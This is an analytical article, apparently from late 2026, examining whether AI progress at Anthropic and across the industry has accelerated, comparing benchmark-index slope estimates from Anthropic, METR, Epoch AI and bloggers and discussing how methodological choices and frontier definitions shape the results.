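Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain. In June, Anthropic gave it 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Even the lower end is about 3 points above the trend line. Anthropic gets these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because each refit keeps so many benchmarks, the intervals probably reflect only about half the uncertainty from benchmark choice. If the true interval were twice as wide, its lower end would nearly reach the trend line, although some of the error would also affect earlier models' scores and so cancel out of the gap between Mythos Preview and the trend.

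### One set of scores, two charts

The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* comes from multiplying two months by the ratio of 4.28, which gives 8.6 months. The author also read the scores off Anthropic's chart, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point gain would have taken only six months at the old rate. The 8.6-month figure is probably too high, because 67.4 points a year would have produced a gain of 11 points in two months. The author thought Mythos Preview was likely an outlier, but explored what would happen if the pace continued.

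In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared two charts that seemed to conflict. One used Epoch AI's scale and showed Mythos Preview on trend, at around 161. The other, from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 system card, showed it representing about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index included more coding and agentic work, while Epoch AI's included more mathematics.

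A reader pointed out that both charts used the same AECI scores. Epoch AI had not yet scored Mythos Preview, so Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale to include models from OpenAI and Google. The first chart therefore contained no new test results for Mythos Preview, and the two charts were not separate measurements of it.

A straight-line conversion cannot remove a jump by itself, because it shifts or stretches all of Anthropic's scores together. A model five months ahead of the company's own trend stays five months ahead. The result changed because the converted score was compared with other companies' models and with Epoch AI's own scores for earlier Claude models.

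The conversion in *How good is Mythos?* also puts Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch AI's index, 1.6 months ahead of the trend for all companies. By the same figures, that trend was at about 157 in early February and 159 in early April. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2, about a month and a half behind the trend, so Anthropic went from behind the trend to about as far ahead of it. A chart of Anthropic's models shows this whole change as a jump, while a chart of all companies shows a new leader slightly above the trend.

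This explains most but not all of the disagreement. Mythos Preview scored about 6 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale and about 8 points higher on Anthropic's. The gain is larger on Anthropic's scale partly because Opus 4.6 scored only about 152.5 on the AECI. This discrepancy between the scales could come from the choice of benchmarks, as Todd suspected, or from noise in either score.

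Todd also mentions a possible scaling error. Anthropic reportedly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the June version, to 130. Todd was told that this made Anthropic's scores too high. Epoch AI gives the October version 134.3, so a simple shift would have made Anthropic's scores about 4 points too low. The newest models' scores would be too high only if another anchor, such as GPT-5 at 150, had stayed fixed, stretching the scale. Either way, the five-month figure would not change, because the error would affect the 5.8 points and the slope by the same factor.

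### How much depended on the benchmarks

*How good is Mythos?* also estimated an Epoch score without using the AECI, by running Epoch AI's public code on Anthropic's published benchmark results. This gave 160.4, which is one month ahead of the trend for all companies, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

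SWE-bench Pro had the most influence, and removing it lowered the estimate by 0.9 points. Mythos Preview's score on it may also be inflated, since Anthropic's own detector found signs that the model might have memorised some of the solutions. The evidence against SWE-bench Verified is stronger, because Mythos Preview scored 93.9% even though OpenAI found that at least 16% of the problems have faults that make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

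The choice of tests mattered even more in cybersecurity, the area for which the model was best known. The same post pooled several cyber evaluations and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend. But Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether models can turn known weaknesses into working attacks, and called Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill.

Two results from the Opus 4.8 system card show how both conclusions could be right. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1% of the software flaws in CyberGym, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. In a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. Its odds of success were therefore 1.8 times those of Opus 4.7 in the first test and about 200 times in the second. The estimate of 200 is rough because Opus 4.7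 succeeded in just three of 250 attempts, but an index with many tests of this kind would show a large jump.

### A jump or a new slope

Opus 4.7 gave the first, weak evidence of what would happen after Mythos Preview. It came out only nine days later, too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, blogger thezvi took Opus 4.7 as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Todd also considered an unusually large training run one of the most likely explanations, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. Such a run could raise capability once without making later progress faster.

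The next releases were a better test. The table shows how Anthropic scored them and how the scores changed when it refitted the index with more data.

| Model | Released in 2026 | AECI at release | AECI in a later refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | About 161 (read off the chart) | 158.9 (June) |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 159.5 (September) |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 160.7 (September) |
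| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | |

Comparisons between models are more reliable within one fit than across fits. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in the June fit, and Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in the September fit, a total gain of about 5 points in five months. Progress appears to have almost stopped after April if we compare the models' scores at release, but each of those scores comes from a different fit.

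At the old slope of 13.6 points a year, the gain over the same period would have been just under 6 points. At the later slopes in the April card, it would have been 12 points or more, reaching 28 at the steepest. The intervals on these scores are several points wide, so the new slope is only roughly known, but a gain of 12 points would have been hard to miss.

The result therefore looks much more like a single jump than a lasting change of pace. The April ratios were so high because a fit made of joined lines can show a jump only as a steeper slope. The June scores led Anthropic to the same view, and by September it was describing the jump as a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend line upwards. Epoch AI's data also fit this view for the field as a whole, since Claude Fable 5, the public release of Mythos 5, was close to the existing trend.

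Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. In July, Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and called the picture "not conclusive". Within about two months, a model outside the larger Mythos class had matched Mythos 5. Either at least some of the gain did not depend on size, or Anthropic had found a way to get it from a smaller model.

The index could also have missed some progress after April, because hard benchmarks were scarce and most of its tests were already too easy to measure the newest models well. These scores all predate Claude Fable 5.2. METR made its own estimate from the AECI in November.

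## METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's public scores up to September 2026 appeared to show one jump in April, then a return to the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, pointed to a lasting change, partly because METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. AP (2026) stated the conclusion more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

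METR's assessors spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the staff use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied instead on the scores Anthropic gave it.

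### Two slopes and a break in October 2025

The benchmark part of the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reanalysis of METR's chart, gives the later slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

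Those slopes are close to those Anthropic had already published. Its April system card gave 14.8 points a year before a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, and 29.6 after it. The April estimate of the later slope used three models and about half a year of data, whereas METR had a full year.

Unreleased models have no release date. According to Brinsa, METR instead used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Mixing the two kinds of date can change the slope. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year and staff get each model two months before the public does. If an analyst dated the older models by public release and the newest by staff access, the last year on the chart would contain 14 months of progress. The later slope would be 17.5 points a year, and the slope ratio would be nearly 1.2 even though progress had not accelerated.

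### A confidence interval and a range across choices

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. The confidence interval is similar, at 1.5 to 2.8, but it measures statistical uncertainty rather than sensitivity to those choices.

Brinsa explains that METR's confidence interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. The interval is lopsided because the earlier slope is the denominator of the ratio. If the later slope is 29 and the earlier one is 15.3, the ratio is 1.9. Lowering the earlier slope by 3 points raises the ratio to about 2.4, while raising it by 3 points lowers the ratio only to about 1.6.

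The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the method while holding the data fixed. It isn't a probability interval, because the methods weren't chosen at random, and adding another unusual method could widen it. More precise scores would narrow the confidence interval but might not narrow this range.

Each estimate in the range also has its own interval. If the fit that gives 1.1 had the same proportional uncertainty as the main fit, its interval would be about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, or no acceleration. On the same assumption, the interval for the fit that gives 2.9 would be about 2.3 to 4.3. The full uncertainty is therefore wider than either published range.

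METR also gave a looser judgement, based on all its evidence, that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels this a confidence interval, but it comes from the team's opinion and not from a calculation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

### Why task difficulty matters most

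According to Brinsa, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores are little help in choosing between them.

A simple example shows how such an assumption can change the measured pace of progress. Suppose a model solves every task easier than its capability level and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level, so converting the score back into capability requires knowing how difficulty is spread across the tasks. The table compares three models, released a year apart, that score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark.

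| Assumed spread of task difficulty | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, with a fixed upper limit | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Bell curve | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logistic (gives the S-curve used in the ECI) | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.1 |
| Laplace (more tasks that are far harder than average) | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.5 |

The rows use different units, but their ratios are comparable. The same three scores can show progress slowing by half or speeding up by half. Going from 80% to 95% requires a much more capable model if there are many very hard tasks, but only a slightly more capable one if difficulty stops at a fixed limit.

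The choice has the most effect near the ceiling, where the newest models score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR lists the increasing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its caveats. Scores near the ceiling mainly determine the later slope, so an assumption about difficulty can change that slope while leaving the earlier one much the same. Adding harder benchmarks would reduce this problem more than adding more easy ones.

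### The benchmarks, the dates and the unreleased models

The choice of benchmarks may affect the estimate less than the assumed curve does. When Anthropic removed families of benchmarks in April, its slope ratio stayed relatively stable. But that check covered an earlier set of models and could not detect a flaw shared by all the benchmarks, such as a lack of messy, open-ended work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) similarly notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

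With a year of data after the break, a small error in the break date should matter much less than it did in April, when the highest of Anthropic's three slope ratios depended on a single model. If the pace really changed in October 2025 from 15.3 to 29 points a year, moving the break two months in either direction would lower the ratio of the average slopes from 1.9 to about 1.75.

The baseline could be a bigger problem. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. A baseline of 17 points a year instead of 15.3 would lower the ratio to 1.7.

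Adding the newest unreleased models seems to have raised the estimate only modestly. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says it rose from about 1.7 in a Claude Haiku system card to about 1.9, and other differences between Anthropic's fit and METR's may account for some of the increase. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the later slope. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the four models are closer to two independent observations than to four.

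Of the choices with published results, the assumption about task difficulty therefore moves the estimate most. Including other companies' models comes next.

### Two readings of the 1.4 figure

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

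If the AECI scores for Anthropic's models were too low at the time of the break, the line before it would rise too slowly and the line after it too fast. With the slopes above, an error of about 2 points in October 2025 would turn a true ratio of about 1.6 into 1.9, and an error of about 4 points would account for the whole difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Errors of this size are possible, since the 95% interval that Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview in June was more than 6 points wide. If the scores were about 4 points too low, the lower figure would be nearer the truth for Anthropic as well.

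The explanation based on tuning supports the higher figure. If other companies had increasingly trained their models towards popular benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, scores would have risen faster than the models' real abilities. A trend that included those scores would be too steep early on, so Anthropic's later gains would look small by comparison, although the trend for Anthropic's models alone would be correct.

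The ratio could fall even if neither explanation were true. With more companies included, it also measures the field's progress rather than Anthropic's. If companies sped up at different times, as nostalgebraist argues, a single break in October 2025 would capture only some of the change. The figure of 1.4 is a good reason to doubt that the pace of AI progress as a whole has doubled, but a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic's has.

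### A jump alone, or a jump and a steeper slope

In April 2026, an acceleration and a one-off jump would have looked similar. If Anthropic's pace had changed from 15.3 to 29 points a year in October 2025, its best model would have been about 7 points above the old trend six months later. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. By October 2026, the gap should have stayed at about 6 points after a jump alone, but grown to about 14 points after a year at the faster pace.

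METR's case against a one-time jump as the full explanation rests on this kind of later evidence. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue for a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace if only public models are counted, but not once the internal models are included. The choice of models therefore affects the conclusion here more than the ratio, since adding a few data points moves the estimate by about 0.2 but removes the main alternative explanation.

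dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways, out of concern that the trend lines framed the data too strongly. One version had no lines at all. Others showed only public models, only Opus models, or the largest model family at each date (Opus until Mythos replaced it). The most informative one excluded Sonnet models and allowed both a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards. It matched the data quite well with a later slope 1.63 times the one before Mythos.

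This fit is closer to METR's than the figures 1.63 and 1.9 make it look. METR's faster period starts in October 2025, but dprkay's earlier slope includes the months from then until Mythos Preview, so its baseline already contains some of the speed-up that METR found. The jump in dprkay's fit accounts for part of the rest. In Epoch AI's study of the 2024 acceleration, a jump combined with a steeper slope also did best.

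In dprkay's version, the slope changes when Mythos Preview arrives. If Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, the effect should have appeared later, because researchers must learn to use a new model well and training takes time. An immediate change would have to come from an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5. When dprkay moved the change to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview arrived, the ratio rose slightly to 1.69.

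Anthropic's models other than Mythos, mostly Opus, have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, about 2.3 times METR's earlier slope. That pace can't last if the Mythos models keep improving at 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller models would soon overtake them. dprkay suggests that Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, though this seems to be only part of the explanation. An Opus-only chart probably exaggerates how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

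dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic's pace has now roughly doubled, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The post also raises the possibility that the pattern is noise, given the large error bars. The data support some change of slope better than they support any particular date for it.

### Which results pass the twofold threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the policy compares the rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and it requires that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

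The table compares the available estimates with a ratio of 2.

| Analysis | Slope ratio | Position relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Just below, with 2 inside the interval |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Both sides |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | Below |
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models | About 1.7 | Below |
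| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 | Below |
| The same, with a ten-week delay | 1.69 | Below |
| Mostly Opus models, without Mythos | About 2.3 | Above |
| Anthropic's April fits | 1.86, 2.00 and 4.28 | Below, at and above |

Most of the point estimates are below 2, but the main fit's interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, if the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale. The best-supported results above 2 come from some of the task-difficulty assumptions, because the Opus chart probably includes a catch-up effect and the 4.28 estimate depends on one model.

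The policy's baseline makes the threshold slightly harder to reach than METR's ratio suggests. METR compared the recent pace with the slope over a whole earlier period, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which cannot be lower than the period's average. With a later slope of 29 points a year, any earlier sustained rate above 14.5 would keep the ratio below 2. However, the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could reach the threshold before its measured pace has doubled.

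Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its filing to go public. Cotra's view is reasonable if we take METR's rounded figure of "about twice" as the measurement, but the AECI results alone don't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems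 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports.

According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a ratio of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because "less than two" was accurate but gave readers the wrong idea of how close the estimate was to the threshold. The gap was only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

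METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse.

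### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. This guess is separate from the ratio of 1.9, which does not identify a cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

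*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines the two judgements into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI. One way to get that figure is to attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI on a log scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra pace instead gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the total were 1.3 or 3 times, which METR said would not surprise it, the log-scale method would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 or 2.4 times.

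Anthropic's August claim and METR's headline figure seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier progress. A company could be progressing twice as fast as before while AI made it only 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Employees' reports of their own productivity are a poor check on the 80% figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Under the relationship Anthropic used in April, an uplift of about 40 times would double the pace of progress, so an uplift of 12 times would make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

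Cotra's assumptions require much less. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress through software alone requires finding improvements to AI methods 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so this would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises that to about 10 because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. On those assumptions, a true twelvefold uplift would be just enough to double overall progress. The polls fit either account, depending on how much a shortage of computing power slows research.

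The people METR interviewed also gave differing accounts of the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### What outsiders cannot check

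Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

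These redactions make the 80% estimate harder to check than the pace. METR published the AECI chart, so dprkay could redraw it. But readers cannot see why METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, or how strong the competing explanations are. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher in the assessment who favored a non-AI explanation, but the explanation itself is redacted: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". Even the unredacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

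METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

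Outsiders can check some of the pace. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's trend also steepened in late 2025 on the ordinary ECI, even without internal models. But outsiders can't reproduce the scores of the unreleased models, which supply much of the evidence that the change was more than a jump. In METR's update two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models.

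## Whose models make up the frontier?

METR's slope ratio for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index also depends on whose models are counted. Charts of the index follow the frontier, which different companies have led at different times.

### Two companies, two breaks

In November 2026, nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch scores one company at a time. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. OpenAI then led for so long that its trend was almost the same as the frontier's. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead.

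On this account, each company sped up once. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace both times, that pace would have increased from about 8 points a year to more than 30. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier instead rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026.

The claim can be checked with the same data. For each company, the table gives a straight-line fit to the models that beat all of that company's earlier ones.

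| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to October 2024 | 11.1 |
| Anthropic | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 18.9 |
| Google | December 2023 to March 2025 | 19.0 |
| Google | March 2025 to August 2026 | 9.7 |

Anthropic's pace barely changed in late 2024, as nostalgebraist says. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 industry records from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the frontier in that period was mostly OpenAI's.

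The sizes of the two breaks are less certain. OpenAI's early slope is only 2.0 because the fit starts with GPT-4, which the company took a year to improve on. Epoch AI's longer series includes two OpenAI models from early 2022. Including them raises the early slope to 7.1, which makes the later pace about twice as fast rather than seven times.

Anthropic's slope was 12.5 points a year over the whole period before September 2025 and 18.9 afterward, an increase of about 50%, well short of a doubling. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's November score of 174 raises the later slope to about 23, nearly 1.9 times the earlier one. The doubling therefore depends heavily on one model, whose score comes from Epoch AI's new Bayesian fit.

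Google doesn't fit the pattern, because its pace halved. The fit probably exaggerates the fall, since its first Google model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was not the largest of its generation, and its last is from the cheaper Flash line. Still, Google shows no sign of a doubling in either year.

Some of the acceleration at the 2024 break remains after removing every OpenAI model. The frontier of the remaining companies rose by about 10 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024 and by about 15 from September 2024 to June 2026, a ratio of 1.5. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each raised this frontier during a ten-week span in early 2025.

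OpenAI moved first and by the largest amount, but its competitors as a group followed within months, so the 2024 break was not purely OpenAI's. The pooled break also looks bigger than it was because Anthropic's and Google's gains could not show up on the frontier until their models passed GPT-4.

### Did the same speed-up arrive twice?

Most people credit reasoning training for the 2024 break and AI coding agents for Anthropic's. nostalgebraist asks why the second break isn't also just the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. The two breaks look alike, and nobody credits coding agents for the first, because agents were too weak in 2024.

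The answer matters for forecasts because a company that adopts a better training method late should settle at a new, faster pace. But if AI is speeding up the research, the pace could keep rising as the AI improves.

The timing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, counts against the late-arrival theory. It came out in February 2025, seven months before the break, and scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's previous best model from four months earlier. The old trend would have given about 4. Progress then slowed to 5 points over the next seven months. So the model seems to have brought a jump in early 2025 rather than a steeper slope in late 2025.

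The theory could still be right if Anthropic introduced reasoning training early but expanded it greatly only later. Public scores can't settle this because they don't include how much reinforcement learning each company did. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too large to double again. If reinforcement learning's rapid growth caused the break, Anthropic's pace should eventually fall back.

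Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) also doubts that AI assistance explains Anthropic's pace. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so unless the two companies work very differently, OpenAI's research should have sped up in the same way. According to OpenAI's November report on its own research, its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens (the units of text that models process) grew by about 900% after July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

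In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's trend had no clear second break up to April 2026. This is a reasonable objection to a large AI effect, but it is premature. Most of the growth in AI use is so recent that the resulting models may not be out yet, and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

A company's trend can also bend because the company has fixed a problem of its own. In November, METR published a chart of OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The trend had a kink around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that mostly public information can explain the kink. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the gains from two years of research all appeared in one model. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

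gw's explanation involves pretraining rather than reasoning training, but it supports the broader idea that companies speed up at different times for their own reasons. The company-level data are good evidence that Anthropic's late-2025 break was not an industry-wide one. They are much weaker evidence about its cause. METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since it began leaves room for both explanations.

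### What a running maximum measures

A frontier is a running maximum, the best score so far at each date. It never falls, even when new models score lower. It also depends on how many models companies release, because more releases make an unusually high score more likely.

Suppose model scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average score doesn't improve. The expected best score among n models is then the average plus 5 × m, where m is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve.

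| Models released (n) | m | Expected best, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 12.1 |

Going from 5 releases to 20 raises the expected best score by 3.5 points, even if the typical model doesn't improve. That is about three months of frontier progress on the Epoch index. Going from 20 to 80 adds only another 2.8 points, so a gradual rise in releases has little effect on the slope of the trend, but a sudden surge could look like an acceleration.

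Epoch AI's September 2026 data show no such surge in 2024, with 50 models released in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 60 in 2025. The rate rose to roughly 95 a year in 2026, based on 58 models by mid-August. In this example, going from 60 models to 95 would raise the expected best by less than a point.

Some of the spread in scores comes from measurement error, and models whose errors happen to be positive are more likely to be on the frontier. If two models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the frontier will include only the higher score, which will be about 1.1 points too high on average.

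GPT-4's score on the frontier may be too high. The frontier uses the March 2023 version, which scores 126.2, while the June version scores 121.9. If both versions were really at about 124, the frontier rose by 6 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not 4, and the pace before the 2024 break would have been higher and the break smaller. The June version may also have been worse than the March version.

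Lucky scores probably inflate the early records more than the later ones, which makes the measured rise slightly too slow. Equal inflation would raise the whole line without changing its slope, but the errors have shrunk over time. GPT-4's 90% interval is more than 9 points wide, while that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, is about 3.

Pooling different companies' models can also make the frontier rise faster over time when no company has sped up, as in the earlier two-company example. It can't make the frontier rise more slowly over time unless a company slows down, because only a faster-improving company can overtake a leader that improves steadily.

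A change of leader may affect charts made from now on. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, and Anthropic's recent slope is steeper than OpenAI's. If Anthropic kept the lead and both companies held their pace, the frontier's slope would rise from 14 points a year to 19 or more. An analyst would then find a breakpoint in mid-2026 even though neither company had changed pace.

Todd noticed that total revenue from frontier AI also seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, and thought Anthropic's growth might slow to the rate of the field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. If one company's revenue starts at $20 billion and doubles each year, and another's starts at $2 billion and grows fivefold each year, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 2.3 in the first year and 2.6 in the second, although each company's growth rate is constant.

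### Which models for which question

The frontier is still the right choice for some questions, though others require different models. Someone who wants to know when AI will first be able to do a dangerous task, for example, should follow the best model, whoever makes it.

| Model set | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Industry frontier | How capable is the best model available at a given date? |
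| One company's best models | Is this company improving its models faster than before? |
| Named flagship releases | How much better is each main generation than the last? |
| A high quantile of all models | How fast are strong models in general improving? |
| All models | How fast is the typical new model improving? |
| Open-weight models | How capable are the models that anyone can download? |

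A company's safety threshold is usually about its own research, so METR's ratio for Anthropic alone suits such a threshold better than its ratio for all developers.

Using named flagships keeps disappointing releases in the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scores 2.4 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5, a gain of about 11 points a year. A frontier chart leaves Sol out because its score of 161.1 is just below the 161.7 of GPT-5.5 Pro, a premium version from April, so OpenAI appears to have made no progress. However, comparing flagships depends on the names companies choose and on an analyst's judgment about which versions are equivalent.

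### Quantile regression and the typical model

Quantile regression follows strong models without depending on the single best one. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which gives a line through the middle of the data. Quantile regression instead charges a different price for errors on each side of the line. If e is a model's score minus the line's value at its release date, the cost is

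q × e when e is positive, and (1 − q) × |e| when e is negative

With q = 0.9, a model one point above the line adds 0.9 to the total penalty, and a model one point below it adds 0.1. The line with the smallest total penalty therefore has about a tenth of the models above it. On the bell curve in the earlier example, this line would be about 6.4 points above the average whether companies released 20 models or 200, though 200 would make the estimate more precise.

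A simple version takes the 90th percentile of each year's models. The table shows this for Epoch AI's data, along with the median and the industry record. Each year's models are treated as one group, dated to its middle release.

| Points a year | July 2023 to July 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry record | 4 | 19 | 16 |
| 90th percentile | 15 | 19 | 10 |
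| Median | 19 | 21 | 11 |

After mid-2024, the record rose almost five times as fast as before, while the 90th percentile rose only about 30% faster and the median sped up even less. The 2024 break was therefore largely a change at the very top. Strong models in general had already been improving quickly, but the record rose slowly until a model beat GPT-4 by a clear margin.

In the last column, the median's pace roughly halves, while the record keeps most of its pace. Someone who looked only at the median would report a sharp slowdown in AI progress in the same months that frontier charts showed none.

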